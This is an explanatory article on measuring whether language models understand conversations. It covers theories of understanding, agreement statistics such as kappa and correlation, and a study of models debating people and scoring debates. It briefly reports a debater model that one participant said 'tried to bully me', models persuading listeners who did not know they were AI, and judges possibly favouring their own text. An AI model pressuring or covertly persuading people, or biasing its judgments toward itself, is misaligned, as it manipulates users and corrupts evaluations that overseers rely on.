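# Measuring whether language models understand a conversation: agreement with human raters and consistency of scoring as evidence

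## What would it mean for a language model to understand a conversation?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers disagree about whether they understand conversations. In one common test, researchers give a model a finished conversation, often a debate, and ask it to score such things as how strong an argument is, whether a reply dealt with an objection, and who won. They then compare the scores with those of human raters and check whether the scores are consistent with one another. Some have taken poor results as a sign that the model does not understand the conversation. Whether they are right depends partly on what "understand" means, which a small invented debate helps to clarify.

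Ana and Ben are arguing about their town library. Ana says it should open on Sundays because people who work all week never get to use it. Ben answers that Sunday staff cost double and the town is broke, and that everyone reads on their phone now anyway. Ana points out that volunteers already run the desk on Thursday evenings and could do the same on Sundays. Ben replies, "Fine, so it's not the money. Good luck finding anyone who'll give up their Sunday."

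A listener who follows this exchange understands a lot. Ana claims that the library should open on Sundays. Her stated reason supports the claim only with assumptions she leaves out, such as that people who work all week are free on Sundays and would come. Ben raised two objections, and Ana answered the one about cost but not the one about phones. When Ben says "fine", he drops the cost objection but still opposes the idea, and when he says "good luck", he is predicting that it will fail.

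Much of this belongs to the discourse context, which is what earlier turns establish and how the claims, reasons, replies and commitments in a conversation relate (commitments are positions a speaker has taken on and can later withdraw). Ana's missing premises and Ben's sarcasm belong to the pragmatic context, which is what speakers intend, assume and imply beyond the literal words. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, also include in it what the speakers feel and which kinds of argument they are open to. The two contexts overlap, and a listener needs both to hear "fine" as a concession on one point only.

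The four turns don't settle who won, though. Ana refuted one objection, but Ben has two left, one of them new, so two people who understood the whole conversation could pick different winners.

### Judges and debaters

Researchers test models on conversations in two roles. A judge model is a language model that scores, labels or compares texts or conversations. For example, it might be given the library transcript and asked whether Ana addressed Ben's counterarguments. A debater model argues one side, so it would have to write Ana's second turn itself. The roles require some of the same abilities, since a debater that misses Ben's concession will waste its next turn arguing about money. But a debater can also do fairly well with fluent, general remarks about libraries. De Wynter and Yuan tested models in both roles and found that they debated persuasively but scored debates rather differently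 from people. They concluded that "successful argumentation does not need understanding".

Developers use judge models to grade other models in evaluations and to select or label training data, and the grades can become part of the case for releasing a new model. If a judge rewards confident prose and overlooks unanswered objections, those errors affect the evaluations and training data that rely on its grades. De Wynter and Yuan also name peer review, content moderation and mental health among the sensitive areas now adopting language models.

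Decisions about how to use an AI can depend on what people mean by "understand". Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, imagine people deciding whether an AI psychiatrist may prescribe drugs for anxiety. They could agree on every test result and still reach different decisions because they disagree about what it takes to understand anxiety.

### Three senses of "understand"

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys the arguments on both sides and cites a 2022 poll of language-processing researchers. The poll asked whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Models have improved enormously since then, but that alone does not settle the question, which was about what is possible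 in principle. Part of the split probably comes from people using the word "understand" in different ways.

In one sense of the word, understanding is an ability. A system understands if it does what someone who understands does, and there is no further hidden fact to look for. In Alan Turing's 1950 test for machine thinking, for example, a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person in written conversation. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework built from questions, answers and explanations, which researchers can adapt to the subject. In the library debate, a model would understand if it could tell which of Ben's objections survived, explain why, and keep doing this when the topic changed to parking fees.

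It is hard to decide which performances count as understanding. Chen and colleagues compare two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. The table system scores higher, but it can't answer for a time that isn't in its table. So anyone who equates understanding with ability should count performance on new cases, not just the score on one fixed test.

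Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case much closer to debate. Each item in one test gave an argument and two statements, and the task was to choose the statement that fit the argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and its negation. The statement that fits is the same kind of premise that Ana left out. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human performance. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the items to make these cues useless, BERT's accuracy fell to roughly that of random guessing. BERT is tiny by current standards, so its result is weak evidence about what a 2026 model can do, but it does show that a model can match people's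 answers about arguments without using the arguments.

"Understanding" can also refer to a system's internal representations and processes. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that understanding requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing it models and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is fractured and falls short of scientific understanding.

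Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of such internal structure. At the lowest level, a model has a concept, which is a single internal feature that responds to the same thing under many descriptions. Their main example is a feature researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. At the second level, the model connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes in the world. At the highest level, it replaces memorized facts with a compact procedure that generates them.

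As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model may represent a concept without using it for its final prediction, so finding a feature is not enough. When the researchers forced the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge, so this feature does affect the output. For the library debate, the equivalent would be an internal state that records that Ben has dropped the cost objection and affects what the model writes next. Beckmann and Queloz add that such mechanisms exist alongside simple shortcuts in the same model, so one has to ask which of them the model used for a given task.

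The most demanding use of "understand" requires grounding, meaning that words must connect to the world, or to experience, in the right way. Searle (1980) gives the classic argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are a story and questions about it. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands nothing of the story. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either.

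The obvious objection is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know that the story was about hamburgers. Defenders of the objection can reply that the man is then running a second system, which understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle responds that the only reason to believe in such a system is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers show understanding is the point in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a broad conclusion about whether human minds are computational from a narrow one about computers. Only the narrow conclusion, that programming a computer may produce the appearance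 of understanding without real understanding, matters for judge models.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, address language models specifically. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It knows no English but is superb at finding statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, and when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can plausibly reply "Cool idea, great job!" But when she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear"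 to the things they refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* with the functionalist view that a concept's meaning comes from the role it plays, not from reference to objects. "Justice" has no object to point at, and a postage stamp could be made of glass, be a barcode, or be larger than a house. Something is a stamp because of its place among other concepts: you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone delivers the letter. Text carries a lot of information about such relations because people with those concepts wrote it. On this view, the octopus has some parts of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks others. Finding out which parts a model has requires examining how its internal states relate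 to each other.

Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to systems trained on form alone. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe current models as learning from human ratings too and, in many cases, handling images and audio. Their octopus example therefore fits today's chatbots less well than it fitted the models of 2020. Searle's argument, by contrast, applies to any program.

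### What a scoring test can measure

Scores are outputs, so they are direct evidence mainly of understanding as an ability and only indirect evidence of internal structure. Chen and colleagues argue that benchmark performance in general can amount to understanding only if understanding is an ability, and is otherwise at best a clue. Scores provide very little evidence about grounding. Searle assumes perfect answers, so no set of scores could count against him. Bender and Koller do expect an ungrounded system to make mistakes eventually, but their example is giving advice on fighting off a bear, which is very different from judging a debate about library hours. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes the embodied, experiential understanding that humans have from functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks,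 which is the kind that scoring tests address.

Even there, a score needs interpreting, and three terms from measurement theory help. Suppose a restaurant owner hiring a cook asks each candidate to rate six soups on a ten-point scale, to find out who has a good palate. Quality of palate is the construct, the property the test is meant to measure. If a candidate gives the same soup an 8 and an hour later a 4, the ratings have low reliability, meaning they contain a lot of random variation. Validity is how far the ratings support the owner's conclusion about palates. If a candidate gives every soup a 7, the ratings are perfectly reliable, but the owner learns nothing about the candidate's palate. Agreement with the owner's ratings can also mislead, because a candidate with an excellent palate who dislikes salt might disagree about every soup, while one who had seen the ratings could match them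 all without having a good palate.

When a language model judges arguments, both the arguments and the model are being tested. The model's scores are supposed to measure the quality of the arguments, and researchers then use those scores to measure the model's understanding. These are separate constructs, so scores that are valid for one are not necessarily valid for the other.

### Two inferences from scores to understanding

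The first inference is that a model does not understand a conversation because its scores do not match people's. De Wynter and Yuan draw this inference explicitly when they write that models "do not work as evaluators because they do not understand" the task. They also state the assumption behind it, that one shows understanding of a set of rules by being able to respond to challenges about them, such as labelling a transcript.

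The second argument is that a model does not understand a conversation if its scores contradict each other. Scores can be inconsistent in two ways. A model may lack repeat-run consistency, giving different scores to the same input under the same settings. Or it may lack part-whole consistency, for example by awarding Ana more points for her arguments and then naming Ben the winner. De Wynter and Yuan rely on the part-whole kind. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, make a similar argument from repeated answers. They put short comprehension questions to seven models, three times each, and gave the same questions to 400 people. A typical item stated that John deceived Mary and that Mary deceived Lucy, and asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. The people were mostly right and hardly ever changed their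 answers. The models as a group were right about as often as chance, and their answers changed when the questions were repeated. The researchers took the errors and the inconsistency together as evidence that the models did not understand language as humans do.

Both inferences have converses, which conclude that a model understands because its scores match people's or because its scores fit together. The original inferences treat agreement or consistency as necessary for understanding, while the converses treat them as sufficient, and one can accept either claim without the other. BERT's result on the felony item is a reason for caution about the converse for agreement. Dentella and colleagues give a reason for caution about the converse for consistency. They found that Google's Gemini gave the same answer all three times on 80% of the questions, but some of those repeated answers were wrong.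 Keller and Eisenmann object to the original inferences on the grounds that cognitive capacities come in degrees, so failure on a particular task does not show that the capacity is absent altogether.

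## How is agreement between a model and human raters calculated?

The same set of labels can score very high on one measure of agreement and very low on another. Suppose people labelled 100 arguments from debates like Ana and Ben's by whether the speaker backed them up. They labelled 80 "reasons given", 10 "some reasons" and 10 "no reasons". For now, we treat these people as a single rater who gave each argument one label, and we compare a judge model's labels with theirs.

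### Agreement on labels

Percentage agreement is the simplest measure:

percentage agreement = 100 × (arguments with the same label) / (all arguments)

Percentage agreement doesn't account for how often two raters would match by chance, which is very often when one label is much more common than the others. If human raters chose "reasons given" for 80% of items, a judge that always gave that answer, without reading anything, would agree with them 80% of the time.

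Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the luck:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement as a proportion. Pe is the agreement one would expect if both raters used each label as often as they did, but without regard to the arguments. It is calculated by multiplying, for each label, the share of arguments the people gave that label by the share the judge gave it, then adding the products. For the constant judge, Pe is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.80. Since Po is also 0.80, kappa is 0.

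Another judge also matches the people on 80 arguments but uses each of the three labels as often as they do. Its Pe is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66, which leaves 34 percentage points of possible agreement beyond chance. The judge achieved 14 of them, so its kappa is 0.14 / 0.34, or about 0.41.

Kappa still counts every disagreement as equally bad. Imagine a near-miss judge that swaps neighbouring labels: it calls all ten "some reasons" arguments "reasons given", calls ten "reasons given" arguments "some reasons", and gets everything else right. A far-miss judge makes the same swap between "reasons given" and "no reasons", which is a much worse mistake. Both have 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.41. Weighted kappa separates them by counting each disagreement according to its size:

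weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose neighbouring labels are one step apart and the two extremes are two steps apart. Chance would then produce an average distance of 0.50 steps per argument. The near-miss judge is off by one step on 20 arguments, an average of 0.20, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.60. The far-miss judge is off by 0.40 on average, so its weighted kappa is 0.20. Many researchers square the distances, which changes the two kappas to 0.76 and 0.02. Researchers choose the weights according to how bad they consider each mistake, so a weighted kappa means little unless they report the weights.

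Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle any number of raters, missing labels, and ordered or unordered labels. It differs mainly in estimating chance agreement from a single pool of all raters' labels. In the example, the constant judge adds 100 "reasons given" labels to the pool, which raises expected agreement to 81% and makes alpha slightly negative.

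Pooling makes sense only if the raters are interchangeable, and Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that people and models are not. Chance-corrected measures allow for random errors, but a model's errors tend to be systematic, so it will repeat a mistake on similar arguments. *Beyond correlation*, their paper, also compares different ways of estimating chance. Randolph's kappa, for example, assumes that all labels are equally likely, so with three labels Pe is always one third. Under this assumption the constant judge scores 0.70, so readers need to know which version of kappa a paper used.

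| Judge | Percentage agreement | Randolph's kappa | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa (unsquared) | Alpha (labels treated as unordered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Near-miss | 80% | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Far-miss | 80% | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

### Agreement on scores

If the raters award points instead of labels, researchers usually report a correlation. With x for the people's score on an argument, y for the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages, Pearson's correlation is

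r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the model's scores rise in a straight line with the human raters' scores. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the arguments. It is harder to interpret when many arguments tie, which is unavoidable on short scales. If a rater scores 100 arguments from 1 to 5, at least 20 of them must share a score.

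Neither correlation takes account of the level of the scores. If people give five arguments 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 points out of ten and a judge gives them 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, both correlations are a perfect 1, even though the judge scores every argument two points higher. Percentage agreement is zero and kappa is slightly negative. The difference doesn't matter if the judge is only used to rank the arguments, but a developer who kept every argument with more than 6 points would keep three using the judge's scores and only one using the people's.

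Two simple averages reveal the problem:

mean absolute error = average of |judge's score − people's score|

signed bias = average of (judge's score − people's score)

The error and the bias are both 2 here. If the judge scored half the arguments two points too high and the other half two points too low, the error would still be 2 but the bias would be 0. Neither number shows whether a judge can tell good arguments from bad ones. When people's scores all lie close to 6, a judge that always answers 6 has a small error, but its correlation with their scores is undefined because its own scores never vary.

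*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compares two small, older judge models with nine human raters on 300 short answers scored from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B had a Pearson correlation of only 0.275 with the average human score, a mean absolute error of 28 points and a bias of +23. Qwen2.5-7B did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.340, an error of 19 points and a bias of +9.5. Subtracting 23 points from each of Llama's scores would remove its bias but leave the correlation at 0.275, so scoring too high was only part of its problem.

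### When raters rarely differ but kappa is low

Percentage agreement can overstate how well a judge matches human raters, as it does for the constant judge, which gives every item the same label. Kappa can understate agreement when one label is very common, and Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990 how it can then be low even though the raters rarely differ.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give a real example of high agreement with a low kappa in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), with 52 joint "yes" verdicts and one joint "no". Because both said "yes" nearly all the time, Pe, the agreement expected by chance, was 0.86 and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that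 the 53 agreements split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

I think the 0.18 is more than a mathematical accident, because at least one specialist said "no" to eight of the eyes, and both said "no" to only one of those. The data contain very little evidence that the two specialists could pick out the same unfit dogs, which was the point of the examination. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each label, and here it was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

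Kappa can still be high when one label is much more common than the other. The specialists said "yes" for about nine in ten right eyes, but they disagreed on only one of the 58, and kappa was 0.91.

Kappa can even be negative when agreement is high, as in one of the cases in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, where the raters never agree on the rarer label. One common remedy for two-label data is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which is 2 × Po − 1. It gives 0.77 for the left eyes, but it treats both labels as equally likely, the same assumption that gave the constant judge a score of 0.70. When nearly every argument in a set of debates comes with reasons, it is most useful to look at the full table of labels, especially the few arguments that people labelled "no reasons".

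### The limit set by human disagreement

So far the people have counted as one rater with fixed labels. Real raters disagree, and their disagreement limits how well any judge can do. Charles Spearman worked out the limit for correlations in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the people)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the arguments rather than rating noise. If two raters are equally noisy and their errors are independent, reliability equals the correlation between their scores.

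Suppose one rater's reliability is 0.5, and a perfect judge gives the scores that infinitely many such raters would give on average. The judge has a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 1, but its correlation with that one rater is √0.5, or about 0.71. A researcher who expected a correlation near 1 would rate the judge too low.

Averaging several raters cancels some of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, where R is the reliability of one:

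reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Five raters at 0.5 each have a combined reliability of 2.5 / 3, or 0.83, which raises the limit to √0.83, about 0.91. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports nearly the same numbers for real ratings of 1,600 news summaries. One crowdworker's reliability in rating coherence was 0.49, and five together reached 0.83, for a limit of 0.91.

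Items often differ in how many ratings they have and how much people disagree about them. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the limit directly from such data. It divides the variance of each item's ratings by the number of ratings to get the noise left in that item's average. Subtracting the typical noise from the total variance of the averages leaves the real variance, and the limit is the square root of the ratio of real to total variance. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

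Cumlin applies this to a model that predicts how good speech recordings sound to listeners. Across all recordings, the model's correlation was 0.873, against a limit of 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392 and the limit fell to 0.701. The drop in correlation is therefore due partly to noise in the listeners' ratings and partly to the model's weakness on these recordings.

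A high limit does not mean that the raters measured the right thing. Three experts had rated the same news summaries as Narayanan's crowdworkers, and both panels' averages were reliable. But the largest judge model that Narayanan tested, Qwen2.5-32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The experts' averages predicted the crowdworkers' averages no better than the judge did. Correcting for noise would not have revealed this disagreement between the panels, because each panel was consistent within itself. The formulas also assume independent errors, but the experts had seen one another's first-round scores before giving their final ones, which may have made their ratings look more reliable than they were.

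### Comparing like with like

Since people don't agree perfectly, researchers often judge a model by whether it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Many measure the model's agreement with the raters' majority label or average score, then compare it with the agreement between individual raters. This favours the model, because an average is less noisy than one person's score and so easier to match.

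A rater correlates more highly with the average of several raters than with one other rater, and Spearman's formula shows by how much. Suppose five raters judge the same quality, each with a reliability of 0.5. The scores of any two of them would correlate at 0.5, while the average of all five would have a reliability of 0.83. If an equally reliable sixth rater took the model's place and we compared her scores with that average, the correlation would be √(0.5 × 0.83), or about 0.65. She would seem to agree with the raters better than they agree with each other, but only because we compared her with their average.

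Elangovan and colleagues found the same effect with labels. In MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, five people labelled each pair by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and the most frequent answer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model seemed as good as a person. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, alpha between the model and the people's label was 0.83, and the model gave a different label about 11% of the time. The model appeared to match people overall because of the items on which they were divided. When fewer than four of the five agreed, alpha was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 between their majority label and the model's answer.

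The human figure for the unanimous items is 1.00 by construction, so comparing it with 0.83 is not fair either. The 11% is still informative, because noise among the raters is a less plausible explanation for disagreement on these items than on any others.

One fairer method is to compare the model with individuals. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 judge models and three trained annotators compare 1,994 answers with reference answers. A judge first needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the people's average, and 36 passed. The researchers then calculated kappa between the judge and each annotator, averaged the three values, and compared the result with the kappas between the annotators, which averaged 0.801:

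z = (judge's average kappa − average kappa between people) / (standard deviation of the kappas between people)

Han and colleagues called a judge human-like if its z was between −1 and 1, and 23 judges met this criterion. Another four scored above 1, meaning they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. Han and colleagues suggest that these "super-consistent" judges may be more reliable than individual people, or may be missing subtleties on which people reasonably differ. The first explanation is unsurprising given the attenuation formula. If raters correlate with each other at 0.5, a perfect judge correlates with each of them at 0.71.

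The z-scores deserve some caution because the standard deviation is calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three annotators. The published values also don't follow from the formula if the human average is fixed. GPT-4.1, for example, has a z of +0.41 even though its kappa of 0.792 is below the human average of 0.801. Han and colleagues say that the human average varies with the model in the group, but their formula for it includes only pairs of people.

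Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare how well the model and one person each match the remaining people. Suppose Ava, Bo and Cy have labelled the arguments. For each argument, the test counts how many of the other two Ava matches and how many the model matches. If Bo, Cy and the model all label an argument "some reasons" and Ava labels it "reasons given", the model does better on that argument. A tie counts for both Ava and the model.

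This produces two shares: how often the model did at least as well as Ava, and how often Ava did at least as well as the model. The model beats Ava if a statistical test shows that

model's share > Ava's share − ε

The allowance ε lets a model pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it would replace, because models are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for other trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The test then repeats the comparison with Bo and with Cy, corrects for having run several tests, and passes the model if it beats at least half of the people. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

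A raw agreement figure means little without a human comparison. On a task with 16 types of word association, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority only 39% of the time but passed the test, since pairs of crowdworkers agreed with each other only 33% of the time. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but beat none of the experts, even with the larger allowance. However, MT-Bench had only about two labels per item, so the test had less data to use.

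The alternative annotator test can favor the constant judge because, for labels, it counts plain matches with no correction for chance. In one set of summary ratings, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores passed the test, while stronger models that gave the top score about 30% of the time did not. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to rare labels in such cases. They also prove that the ideal judge under their test always predicts the label most annotators chose for each item, so a model gets no credit for being right when most annotators are wrong.

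A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), corrects for chance agreement. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for panels of three people, replaces one person's label on each item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. The model passes if the test rules out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. When models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) across 18 models and 20 datasets. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 47%.

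No model passed on the dataset of persuasiveness judgments, the one closest to scoring a debate. The people's alpha was 0.31, and replacing one of the three people with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it to 0.06. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the people's alpha is at least 0.2, because in their simulations even random labels began to pass once it fell below 0.1. The test uses human labels as its only standard, so it cannot detect mistakes that the model and the people share.

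## What happened when models scored debates between people and language models?

De Wynter and Yuan's study uses both agreement and consistency as evidence that language models do not understand conversations. People debated language models, and five annotators and four other language models scored the transcripts. The study came out as a preprint in July 2025 and in its final form in *Findings of ACL*, a computational linguistics publication, in July 2026. The numbers below come from the preprint.

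### An earlier study of peer reviews

The same researchers had already reached a similar conclusion about models that scored well. *I'd Like to Have an Argument, Please* (2023) tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on peer reviews of scientific papers and the authors' replies. In one task, the models had to find the arguments by marking where each began and which sentences belonged to it. In the other, they had to match each of the reviewer's arguments to the reply that addressed it, if there was one. On a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed and false answers, GPT-4 scored 70.6 at finding arguments, just below the best specialized system's 72.4. It scored 53.8 at matching them, well above the best specialized system's 39.9.

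The researchers then changed the input and output format but kept the task description the same. GPT-4 scored 70.6 at finding arguments when the sentences were numbered and it could answer with the numbers, but 64.5 when it had to copy out the sentences. GPT-3's score dropped much further, from 62.0 to 39.9. When GPT-4 had to report the matching arguments as a grid of zeros and ones, it scored 9.9, below the 14 expected from random guessing. Giving the models more than four worked examples also generally lowered their scores. De Wynter and Yuan concluded that the models were not reasoning about the arguments, because such small changes should not matter much to a system that reasons.

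This is decent evidence that the scores depended on more than skill with arguments, but some of the format changes made the task harder in ways unrelated to arguments. When the models copied out sentences, only an exact match counted, so a copying error was penalized as much as a missed argument. Even a person who had matched every argument correctly might make mistakes filling in a large grid of zeros and ones.

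GPT-4's answers also varied less with the format when it worked through the text line by line first. De Wynter and Yuan attributed this to the fixed template it followed, not to reasoning. They relied partly on statistical tests with large p-values, which they took to show that the answers were the same on average, but a large p-value only means that a test failed to find a difference.

They acknowledged that recognizing an argument is not the same as judging how good it is. The debate study tested models on both.

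### The debates and their rules

The study covers 51 debates with 984 utterances. In 10 of them a person debated ChatGPT, and in 28 a person debated GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to follow formal debating rules. In the other 13, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 debated each other under the same rules. The human debaters were volunteers with no professional debating experience, and they knew their opponent was a language model. They chose their own topics, preferably ones they had strong opinions about, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "weed should be legal in the UK".

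The rules came from DE, a formal dialogue model that Yuan, Moore and Grierson published in 2008 for educational debates. A formal dialogue model treats a conversation as a game and specifies which moves the players can make. In DE, a player can assert a claim, ask whether the other player accepts a claim, challenge a claim by asking for reasons, withdraw a commitment, or demand that the other player resolve a contradiction. Some moves restrict the reply. If Ben asked Ana whether Sunday staff cost double, she could only say yes, say no, or decline to commit herself. If Ben said "Fine, so it's not the money" and later complained about the money again, Ana could demand that he pick one position.

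De Wynter and Yuan put a version of these rules into the debater model's instructions. In early tests, the debater sometimes questioned every statement its opponent made, so they limited the number of questions and added rules for conceding. On each turn, the model also wrote notes on what it took the opponent's position and strategy to be, then on its own, and it received these notes again on later turns. Checking the notes against the transcripts would be a fairly direct way to test whether the debater was following the conversation.

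### Did the models persuade people?

After the debates, 11% of the people who debated the model with formal rules said they had changed their position, compared with 3% of those who debated ChatGPT. The 11% represents only about three of 28 people, and the 3% cannot be a share of ten debates, because one change of mind would already be 10%. Participants also rated the model with formal rules as more persuasive, at 3.8 out of 5 against 3.1 for ChatGPT.

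People conceded in 10 of the 28 debates with the rule-following model and in 1 of the 10 with ChatGPT. Only about three of the 28 said they had changed their position, so most of those who conceded kept their opinion. Their comments suggest that some stopped because the model's long, fast replies were hard to keep up with. One wrote that "it tried to bully me", though another liked the "good follow up questions".

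Language models write quickly and grammatically, which could make their arguments seem better than they are. To reduce this effect, de Wynter and Yuan converted the transcripts to audio with two similar male voices and played them to three groups of five listeners. One group did not know that AI was involved, another knew that at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and the third knew which speakers were AIs. Listeners who did not know about the AI reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with 34.1% and 34.9% in the other two groups.

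The difference is large, but each group had only five people, so it could partly reflect who was in which group. The 62% includes people who changed their position only slightly. It also includes listeners who came round to the human's side, so it doesn't measure how often the model persuaded people. Listeners rated their agreement with each topic before and after the debate, and these ratings changed slightly in the uninformed group but not in the other two.

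*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models can debate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B debated 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates of six turns each, and five independent raters judged each anonymized debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the people on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. Models of this generation could therefore compete with experienced debaters. This doesn't show whether they understood the debates, which de Wynter and Yuan tried to test with the judge models.

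### How people and models scored the debates

Five professional annotators read the transcripts without knowing that some of the debaters were models. They picked out the arguments in each turn, including those with unstated premises or no reasons, and scored each argument on seven criteria. They also named a winner or declared a draw. De Wynter and Yuan had revised the instructions after a practice round with the annotators. They combined the five sets of labels by majority vote and broke ties with a rounded average.

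The first six criteria use labels from 0 to 2. For C-5, for example, a speaker gets a 0 for addressing none of the counterarguments, a 1 for some and a 2 for all. Ana's second turn in the library debate would get a 1, because she answers the objection about cost but ignores the one about phones. Her first turn would get a 2, because the instructions also assign a 2 when nobody has raised a counterargument yet. For C-6, raters give each argument between −2 and 2 points.

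The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, Microsoft's Phi-3.5, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. De Wynter and Yuan chose models that had not taken part in the debates, in case a judge favored its own text. The judges received the same criteria as the annotators, along with examples from other debates. For each turn, a judge read the transcript up to that point, copied out the arguments in the turn and labelled them. The researchers also tested GPT-4o with a prompt that an algorithm had revised to reduce errors on the first transcript.

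The annotators' average weighted kappa with each other was 0.86 on C-0 to C-6, but only 0.41 on the winner. The table shows the highest weighted kappa that any judge reached with the annotators' combined labels.

| Criterion | Question | Highest kappa | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-0 | Does the speaker give reasons for the thesis? | 0.30 | GPT-4o, optimized prompt |
| C-1 | Are the reasons consistent with each other and the thesis? | 0.61 | GPT-4o |
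| C-2 | Are the reasons relevant to the thesis? | 0.61 | GPT-4o |
| C-3 | Do the reasons strengthen the thesis? | 0.37 | GPT-4o, optimized prompt |
| C-4 | How convincing is the argument? | 0.49 | GPT-4o |
| C-5 | Has the speaker addressed the counterarguments? | 0.34 | GPT-4o, optimized prompt |
| C-6 | How many points does the argument deserve? | 0.48 | GPT-4o |
| C-7 | Who won the debate? | 0.49 | GPT-4o |

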